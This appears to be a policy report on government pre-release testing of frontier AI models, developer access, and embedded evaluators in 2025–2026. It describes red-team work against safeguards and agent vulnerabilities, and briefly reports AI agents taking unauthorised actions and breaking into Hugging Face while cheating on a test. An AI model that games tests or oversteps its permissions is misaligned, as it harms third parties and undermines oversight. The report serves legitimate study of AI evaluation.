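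If the bill passed, careless developers would have to submit their models to release them legally, just as careful ones would, so outsiders could infer nothing about a developer from the fact that it had given access. This is a weak argument against the bill, since the NSA could also make careless developers fix what it found. Meta's position would no longer depend on progress in working out the details.

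Even then, some choices would remain voluntary. The bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline for finishing the review, and a developer under commercial pressure would be tempted to launch on day 61. A developer could still choose to wait for the testers to finish, delaying its release longer than the law required. If the dates were public, anyone could see which developers had waited.

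## ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5: what deeper access looked like in 2025

The announcements of the testing agreements give little detail about what a developer hands over. The fullest public accounts date from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their recent work with the US center and the UK institute. OpenAI's account covers two products it released that summer: ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer to carry out tasks for its user, and GPT-5, then the company's flagship model.

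### What OpenAI provided

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US center looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, while the UK institute tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products to make biological weapons.

OpenAI gave the UK institute much more than a customer gets:

- versions of its models with some of their safeguards removed;
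- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released;
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the reasoning of its safety monitors, which are separate models that watch for misuse and write out their thinking as they go, so that testers could see why a monitor had caught or missed something;
- the ability to test one safeguard at a time, with others switched off.

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept locking the testers out.

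The work began in May 2025 and continued through both launches, in July and August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for the testers.

OpenAI says it didn't tie this work to any one launch. That probably improved the testing, but it makes the timing harder to judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, critics could ask whether the institute had the model before 25 March. A rolling arrangement has no such obvious deadline, and OpenAI doesn't say which version of GPT-5's safeguards the institute had tested by launch day.

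The US center seems to have had less access to ChatGPT Agent. It saw the product early, which helped its staff understand how OpenAI had built it, but it attacked the system only after the release, when people were already using it. OpenAI called this a preliminary step into a new kind of testing. For more than a year before that, the center had measured the abilities of OpenAI's models in areas such as hacking and biology.

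### What the testers found

The US center found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The center first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

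The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect harmful content. By the end, a tester needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker.

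These results show that the tests were useful, but they are weaker evidence of how careful OpenAI is. The one-day repair was fast, but hijacked accounts would have driven customers away, so a careless company would probably have hurried too. The three months OpenAI spent on biological safeguards are better evidence, because the victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who had never paid OpenAI. Still, a careless company might have done the same work for fear of a scandal.

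OpenAI doesn't mention any fix that it refused to make because it cost too much, or any launch that it delayed until the testers were satisfied, though an outsider would learn most from these. It writes that "some" of the institute's reports led to each kind of fix, which leaves open whether it acted on all of them. MPs asked the British government for this sort of information in 2024 and didn't get it at the time.

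### Anthropic's account and the governments' replies

The access Anthropic gave looks very similar. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that both governments tested several versions of its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The company supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and its detailed rules about forbidden content. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores for their attempts. At critical times the teams were in touch every day.

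Anthropic's account is less precise than OpenAI's because it gives no count of the weaknesses and no success rates. But Anthropic says that after the testers found a way around its filters, it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of problem instead of patching the one weakness. A company that wanted only to look cooperative would have had little reason to take on such an expensive redesign, though Anthropic is the only source for the story.

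Both governments confirmed the outline of the companies' accounts. On the same day as the companies' posts, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credited both companies with providing "in-depth model access", including "non-public tooling and safeguard details". It gave no findings of its own and referred readers to the companies' websites. The US center did the same two weeks later in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

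The figures for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 therefore come from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's post is also the source for the institute's opinion that the company's safeguards had become substantially stronger. The testers are unlikely to have recommended the posts if they thought them false, so the numbers are probably right. But the posts also make the testers look good, and their recommendation doesn't show that the companies left nothing out.

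Nine months earlier, the two governments had published their own summary of what they tested and found in each area, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, along with a longer technical report. By September 2025 the testers had deeper access, but the public was relying on the companies to describe the results.

### What is known about the other developers

Much less information is available about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcements of their agreements don't distinguish one company's access from another's. Model cards, which some developers call system cards, can be vague about outside testing, as Google's was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a card that named a government tester might not show which version the testers had or for how long.

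The table groups the evidence by who vouches for it. "Undisclosed" means neither the government announcements nor the company's reported statements settle the point.

| Developer | Supplied reduced-safeguard models | Explained how its safeguards work | Allowed repeated rounds of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's claim only | OpenAI and the UK institute agree | Both describe ongoing work; weekly meetings are OpenAI's claim |
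| Anthropic | Anthropic's claim only | Anthropic and the UK institute agree | Both describe ongoing work; daily contact is Anthropic's claim |
| Google | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, though the UK institute has tested several models |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The US center's statement that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards doesn't show which developers do so. NIST made the statement on the day it announced the three new agreements. Until then only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, so those two could have supplied nearly all the models the statement refers to. Some of the other developers may have sent models informally before signing, but nobody has said whether those models had their safeguards removed.

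The same difficulty arises in the two governments' July 2026 comparison of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with leading American models. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers ran the closed American models, whose weights aren't public, with their system-level safeguards switched off. Customers can't do that, so the developers presumably helped. But the assessment groups the best American models together, reporting that they completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 17 for Kimi K3. It doesn't record which developers switched off their safeguards, or whether any refused.

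### Whether depth tells developers apart

In the earlier example with two levels of access, careful developers chose the deeper level only if outsiders were likely enough to find out. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their deeper access themselves, and the UK institute backed up their accounts. Since publishing a blog post takes little effort, the other companies' silence could count against them.

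How much outsiders can infer from a developer's silence depends on how often developers that give deep access say so. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a developer gave deep access, and that a developer that didn't would never claim it had, because the testers could contradict it. If half of the developers that gave deep access would publish an account, silence lowers that chance to a third. If only one in ten would, the chance falls only to about 47%.

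The right figure is unknown. A company might keep quiet because its lawyers worry about describing its defences, or because it supplied something valuable and doesn't want rivals to know. While Trump's executive order on testing was unfinished, the White House reportedly told the US center to take down its announcement of the May agreements, so a company might reasonably have concluded that officials didn't want publicity. Silence from Google, Microsoft and xAI in late 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than silence in 2025 would have been.

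For deeper access to tell developers apart, it also has to be harder for careless developers than for careful ones. OpenAI had to do a good deal of custom work and reveal details of its safeguards that would help an attacker if they leaked. A careless company would have fewer safety staff to spare for this work and more flaws for the testers to find. But some careless companies might still find it worthwhile, because they would get months of expert help, could keep the findings private, and could ignore any that were expensive to fix.

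OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers such similar access in 2025 that its depth can't distinguish the two companies from each other. It might distinguish them from other developers, but outsiders have detailed evidence from only one period, and a developer's practices can change. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of British pre-release testing, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* contrasted this with the access Anthropic gave in 2025.

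### Why a tester might reveal very little

The testers could settle much of this by publishing what access each developer gave them. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) explains why a tester might prefer not to. In his model, sellers know the quality of their products and buyers don't, but a certifier can find out. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal, and each seller decides whether to pay. Lizzeri found that a certifier with no competitors makes the most money by revealing nothing, or at most whether a product meets a minimum standard.

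Suppose five sellers have products worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and buyers assume anyone who skips the test has the worst product. If the certifier reveals the value of each product, no seller will pay a fee higher than its product is worth. Three sellers will pay if the fee is 2, and two will pay if it is 3, so the certifier collects 6 either way. If it reveals only that a seller took the test, buyers will pay 2, the average value, for any tested product. All five sellers will then pay a fee of just under 2, and the certifier collects almost 10. Even the seller with the best product pays, because buyers would otherwise think its product was worthless.

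Government testers don't charge a fee, but they need access, and they may get more of it by promising to say little. In the worked example with K at 4, every developer agrees to a test. If the testers began publishing how each developer had behaved, a careless developer's loss from the test might rise from 5 to 9. Its payoff would then be at most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so it would refuse. Outsiders could tell the two types apart, but the testers would lose access to half the models, including the ones that most need testing.

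The New York Times visited the UK institute in May 2026. The Star's republished version of the article, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini, and that it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Because the criticism applies to every developer, it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

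During the visit, the institute's testers got a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, and the newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. The newspaper named OpenAI in another case, in which the testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT. If the institute published how long its testers needed for every developer, outsiders could rank the developers' safeguards. Criminals could use the ranking too, which is a good reason not to publish the times, at least until the companies have fixed the problems.

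Lizzeri's result doesn't fully apply here. The institute isn't trying to make money, and it publishes some findings about named models. It released results on Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, six days after the company announced the model. But those results covered what the model could do, and a careful developer can still build a dangerous model. Lizzeri's certifier is also the buyers' only source of information, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could release information themselves.

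He also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because better sellers prefer a certifier that reports their quality. The two government offices often work together instead of competing this way, and a developer can give access to both. Private evaluators might compete for careful developers by publishing more, but they would have to offer something that the governments don't.

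### The halt in US publication

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that US administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Trump's executive order on testing. The story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the center was still testing models internally. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing and complained that the executive order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

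Lizzeri's argument doesn't explain this very well. The center didn't choose to reveal less to attract developers, and at least one developer, OpenAI, had called the previous week for the government to give the center more resources and responsibilities.

The halt wasn't immediate or complete. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, and the center updated it on 12 August. That seems to be the last model evaluation it has published.

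Outsiders lost less information about American developers from the halt than it might seem, because the center had already stopped publishing much about them. NIST's list of its announcements up to June 2026 includes the 2024 joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The later evaluations of named models on the list are of DeepSeek models, which the center could download without asking. So the halt mostly cut off reports about companies that had never agreed to a test. For this report's question, it matters mainly because it prevents the center from publishing about American companies again as its access improves.

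The center still publishes advice on testing methods. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft guide to measuring "SI-driven uplift", or how much a model adds to what its user could do alone. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. The center has also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. These documents don't identify which developers allow good tests, though readers may learn from them how to run one.

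The center's lack of a permanent director could make the halt harder to reverse, because an acting head who also runs a whole agency is probably in a poor position to argue with the White House about publishing. The director who lost the job in April was a former Anthropic researcher, and the Journal reported that some officials blamed the administration's feud with that company. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would fill in. Raman still had both jobs in November.

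On 3 August five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decides to restrict access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested records about the government's unpublished testing framework and then sued for them. It received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

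### What the testers know and the public doesn't

Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares the center with the American agency that crash-tests cars. That agency shares its crash data with the public, so car buyers can use its results, but people choosing between AI developers mostly can't use the center's.

After working with OpenAI every week for three months, the UK institute's staff must know which of their reports the company acted on, how long it took and what it argued about. They can compare this with other companies whose models they have tested. The depth of access a developer gives could therefore be a good signal to officials, even if its acceptance of testing is a poor signal to outsiders.

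According to the New York Times, the institute's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained and created. They can watch a company repair its safeguards, but that usually costs little compared with retraining a model or cancelling a release. They may therefore know how responsive a developer is without knowing what it would do when a great deal of money was at stake.

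This knowledge could also disappear, because nobody has published a record of how each developer behaved. Much of what is known probably exists in internal files and the testers' memories. The US center has lost staff as well as two directors in 2026, and a new director would have to learn again which developers had been careful.

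## Claude Mythos 5.1: access withheld at a government's request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, without letting the UK institute test it first. In June, according to Westminster Brief, a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to see earlier versions of Mythos and its sister model, Fable, before their release.

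Outsiders first judged Anthropic's September decision knowing only that it had not given the institute access. About two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from Britain until American testing was finished, and outsiders reassessed the decision.

### Events from September to December

Anthropic released two products on 1 September. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, while only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity could use Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic called them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The institute could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer from the day it came out. It lacked time with the model before launch and access to Mythos 5.1,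 whose looser safeguards make it more useful for measuring dangerous abilities. Neither Anthropic nor the British government seems to have said whether the institute saw Fable 5.1 early.

By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that the UK institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The newspaper wrote that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American developers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that "only last week" the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

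The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. This was unusual, since Google, not the institute, had disclosed the late test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that he added that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That is narrower than testing every leading model, and an institute with that aim could miss an upgrade like Mythos 5.1 without calling it a failure. The institute also said Anthropic had made clear at release that no organisation outside the United States had the model. But Anthropic didn't tell the institute why, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit.

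On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House's request. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly told the US center in June to stop publishing its assessments. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before the developers shared new models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic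 to withhold models from UK agency*.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, presumably meaning Opus 5.5. The evidence for a second refusal is thin, because Politico had reported a request and Kelly assumed that Anthropic had obeyed it for the new model. Neither company had answered his questions, and his headline says only that they "could" withhold models.

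On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In a speech in London the next day, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had been working with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He also confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

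The word "retain" contains no admission that Britain had lost anything, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The test of Gemini 4 Argon does not show that the White House had changed its mind, because the request Politico reported concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

The next public evidence came on 1 December, when the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed to be very hard to attack. The institute ran both models with their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI presumably helped with that, so it was probably still giving the institute deep access. It isn't clear whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did. The institute plans to try other companies'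 models on the same kind of test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so Anthropic's absence from these results doesn't mean much yet. But by early December no official seems to have named an Anthropic model that the institute had tested since the reversal.

Much of this account depends on people who would not give their names. The table separates what officials have said publicly from the rest.

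| Claim | On the record | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| The institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | The institute's director, in a letter to MPs | A British government source, in the Financial Times |
| It tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The director and the Cabinet Office | |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back | Nobody | Two unnamed sources in Politico; a British official, to Bloomberg |
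| That request is why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | Nobody | An inference by Politico and others |
| Anthropic also withheld Opus 5.5 | Nobody | Kelly's reading of Politico's report |
| The White House reversed the request | Narayan, though he spoke of retaining access | The Telegraph |
| The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Narayan | |

### Whether it was the first

Mythos 5.1 was not the first major model a developer had kept from the institute before launch, although the Financial Times reported that it was. Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, only after releasing it in March 2025. Anthropic had also released Claude 3 without a British test in March 2024, so ITPro's narrower claim that the institute had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model was wrong too. The institute was only a few months old when Claude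 3 came out, which may be why nobody counted that release.

Mythos 5.1 may be the first known case in which a developer left the institute out because its own government wanted it to. Google had left a similar gap 18 months earlier, with no known government request to excuse it. The Financial Times was therefore wrong to imply that every developer had kept to a common practice until Anthropic broke it. Being the first to leave the institute out at a government's request is much less damaging to Anthropic than being the first to break a common practice.

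### What observers inferred before and after

In the first two weeks, most commentators treated the missing test as Anthropic's choice. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had "declined to submit" the model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the UK institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that depended on volunteers had "no teeth".

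Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such cases because the US government increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed this one on Britain's regulation of online speech.

Some British officials had already suspected a request from the US government but couldn't confirm it, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language account of the Financial Times story. Officials had been worried about losing access since at least August, when the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to new models. Anthropic's public announcement also contained a clue. It said the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access, which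 could have seemed routine in early September.

After Politico's report, McBride's explanation looked the most plausible. Byrne's looked weak, since the American official had described a policy for every new frontier model and was not reported to have mentioned British speech laws. Brundage's remark still holds as a comment on the institute's future, but it is no longer much of a criticism of Anthropic. Newton-Rex's point about voluntary testing also still holds, although a British law requiring access would have put Anthropic under opposite demands from two governments.

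Some later accounts overstated what was known. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated as fact that the White House's request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and there are reasons to doubt that the request was the whole explanation. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it may have come after 1 September. If the request applied to every new frontier model, it is odd that OpenAI shared Astra, unless American testers had already finished with that model. American organisations also already had Mythos 5.1, so a hold that lasted only until they had tested it might have ended before the launch.

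Still, an American decision of some kind is the most likely reason. Anthropic had kept the model from every organisation outside the United States, and it would have had little need to do that if it only wanted to avoid British testers. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it didn't have Mythos 5.1 either. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun deciding which partners could have Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. If that arrangement covered Mythos 5.1, the administration could have kept the institute off the list without making a separate request.

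How much the news should have changed opinions of Anthropic depends on how often government requests like this one are in force. In the example used for Google's record, a careful developer gives the institute early access to 80% of its models and a careless one to 50%, so a single missed test lowers an outsider's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to 29%. If a request that neither type would defy is in force half the time, a careful developer misses 60% of tests and a careless one misses 75%, so a missed test lowers the belief only to 44%. If such a request is in force 80% of the time, the belief falls only to 48%.

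### Why a strong request makes developers act alike

When a developer's own government asks it to withhold a model, accepting British tests risks angering the government that matters most to the developer. The request therefore lowers K, the net political reward for accepting those tests in the worked example. If the request pushes K below −3, every developer refuses, so outsiders who know about the request learn nothing from a refusal.

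When the request is weaker, the result depends on whether outsiders know about it. If K is −2 and outsiders haven't heard of the request, they assume that a developer that refuses access is careless, so refusing is worth 0. A careful developer gets 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 from granting access, so it does so despite the request. A careless one would get at most 4 − 2 − 5 = −3, so it complies. If the request becomes public and outsiders no longer take refusal as a sign of carelessness, refusing is worth 4 × 50% = 2, so the careful developer also complies.

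So publicity protects a careful developer that had no real choice from an unfair loss of reputation, but it also gives other developers an excuse, including those that could have resisted. A government that wants its request obeyed would therefore gain by publicizing it, at least when the pressure is moderate. The White House official who described the policy to Politico may not have intended this, but the effect would be the same.

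When the request is strong (K = −4), a careful developer withholds access whether or not the request is public. Keeping the request secret therefore only misleads outsiders, who wrongly conclude that the developer is careless. Some of the criticism of Anthropic in early September may have rested on this mistake.

### Whether Anthropic could have resisted

A critic could reply that a request isn't an order, and that a careful developer is by definition one that makes real sacrifices for safety. An unnamed administration official, responding to reports that the White House was controlling access, said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

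Two weeks after ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its new models, and OpenAI agreed, though its executives said the voluntary process in Trump's executive order didn't exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Politico reported that both companies had to choose between withholding models from the UK institute and risking the White House's displeasure, according to Enikos' Greek summary, *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. That displeasure could have been expensive for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company.

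It also isn't obvious that defying the request would have made anyone safer. A careful developer might agree that American officials should have time to protect their own systems from a model that is unusually good at hacking. But the US center had only a few dozen technical staff, so waiting for it could take a long time, and the British testers might have found flaws that it missed. People who cared only about safety could reasonably disagree about whether to comply, so complying is weak evidence of a developer's type.

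Outsiders would have learned much more about the developer if it had defied the request. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer is careful, and that one in five careful developers would defy a request like this, compared with one in twenty careless ones. They would then put the chance at 80% if the developer defied the request and 46% if it complied. Refusing access is informative when almost every developer accepts testing, but when almost every developer would obey a request to refuse, granting access is more informative.

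Anthropic could have complied and still said publicly that the government had asked it to hold the model back, if that was the reason. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the company had "made clear" to the government that the staggered release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But a careless company would also complain about a restriction on its sales, so such a protest is weak evidence that a company is careful.

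Anthropic could also have postponed the launch until the institute could test the model. As far as anyone has reported, the White House didn't insist on a 1 September release, so Anthropic could have waited without disobeying anybody, though it would have lost revenue. This is probably the best argument that its conduct still counts against it. I think it counts only slightly, because American organisations had already seen the model and Anthropic couldn't have known how long the wait would be.

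### What the difference in early September shows

OpenAI gave the institute Astra at about the time that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. This would be strong evidence that OpenAI was careful if both companies had been under the same request. But the request may not have reached OpenAI by then, or the American testers may have already finished with Astra, so that sharing it defied no request. Axios reported that OpenAI had been working closely with the administration on its releases since before the June order to Anthropic, which makes an early American review plausible. In either case, OpenAI gave the institute only ordinary access, which in the earlier example raises an outsider's belief only from 50% to 62%.

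Another difference was that OpenAI was about to release Astra to the public, while only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. British people therefore had less immediate need for Mythos 5.1 to be tested, but this excuse is weaker because Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, went on general release the same day.

Another possibility is that Anthropic resented the institute's criticism. In August the institute had caught both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions in its tests, but OpenAI went on giving it access.

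The Next Web suggested in September that Anthropic's next launch would settle the matter, since Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if the institute received the next model before release. That was a sensible test at the time, but Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, apparently while the White House's request was in force. Even if Anthropic did withhold Opus 5.5 from the institute, the decision would reveal little about the company. OpenAI released two models that day under the same request, and nobody seems to have established whether the institute saw them first.

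Launches after 12 October are more useful, because the developers were apparently free to choose again. To judge those launches, outsiders would need to know which models the institute saw before release and whether Washington had made a new request in the meantime. Narayan didn't rule out another request. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

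## Embedded evaluators and the White House accord, autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, eleven days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a much deeper kind of access. As far as anyone has reported, no government had asked for it. In the two-level model, when ordinary tests no longer distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, the careful developer does something the careless one would lose too much by copying. Amodei's commitment looked like a real example. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it.

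### What embedded evaluators add, and what they cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team from an outside organisation such as METR. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during and after training. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, although embedded evaluators are there by invitation and lack the legal powers that support bank supervisors.

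Government testers mostly see a model shortly before its launch and measure what it can do. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees. They might learn whether managers postponed a launch when staff found a problem, which is much closer to what outsiders want to know about a developer.

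Embedded evaluators could also look at models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A check just before launch would come too late to prevent accidents like that.

Anthropic already published reports hundreds of pages long on its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

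Anthropic and Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. This is the most visible cost, but it is small for a company valued at close to $1 trillion, and a careless company could pay it as easily as a careful one.

Exposure is probably a bigger burden. Companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. In the negotiations, they discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Leaks would hurt careful and careless companies alike, but an embarrassing report would hurt careless ones more because evaluators would have more problems to find. Such a report could also come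 at a bad time for Anthropic, which, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share sale.

### Who followed

Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, which reprints a Guardian report. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which welcomed posts by Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Of the five, only Amodei and Altman seem to have committed their own companies. The five include nobody from Meta or Nvidia, though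 both companies signed the White House accord later that month.

OpenAI copied the promise in less than a day, whereas 20 months passed between the first signatures on the US testing agreements and the next. It is hard to see how a promise that rivals can copy so quickly could distinguish anyone. The political reward for making it was also unusually large that week, because the Hugging Face attack was still in the news and a researcher who had worked at both companies had just quit, accusing them of gambling with people's lives. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of the share sale, though he himself took Amodei's worries at face value.

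Amodei would probably not mind being copied. He has long described Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure makes the others follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. In November he proposed writing embedded evaluators into law. If that happened, having them would no longer distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, and models would probably be safer. So the essay may be a poor example of a company trying to set itself apart, even if the company is careful.

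### Why promises can pool when delivery does not

A company spends almost nothing when it makes a promise, but later it bears either the expense of keeping the promise or the damage from breaking it.

Suppose any developer gains goodwill worth 6 points by promising embedded access. A careful developer loses 1 point by keeping the promise, a careless one loses 5, and either loses 8 if caught breaking it. The numbers are again arbitrary. If outsiders have a 50% chance of catching a broken promise, a developer that breaks its promise loses 4 points on average. A careful developer therefore nets 6 − 1 = 5 by keeping its promise and 6 − 4 = 2 by breaking it, while a careless one nets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. Since a developer that never promises gets nothing, both kinds make the promise, but only careful developers keep it.

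This works only while the chance of being caught is between 12.5% and 62.5%. If it is lower, even the careful developer in this example does slightly better by breaking its promise. If it is higher, careless developers keep their promises too, so outsiders again can't tell them apart, even though every developer now has evaluators inside.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI had delivered by December

Anthropic began to deliver on its promise 33 days after making it. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access and would publish their risk assessments. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

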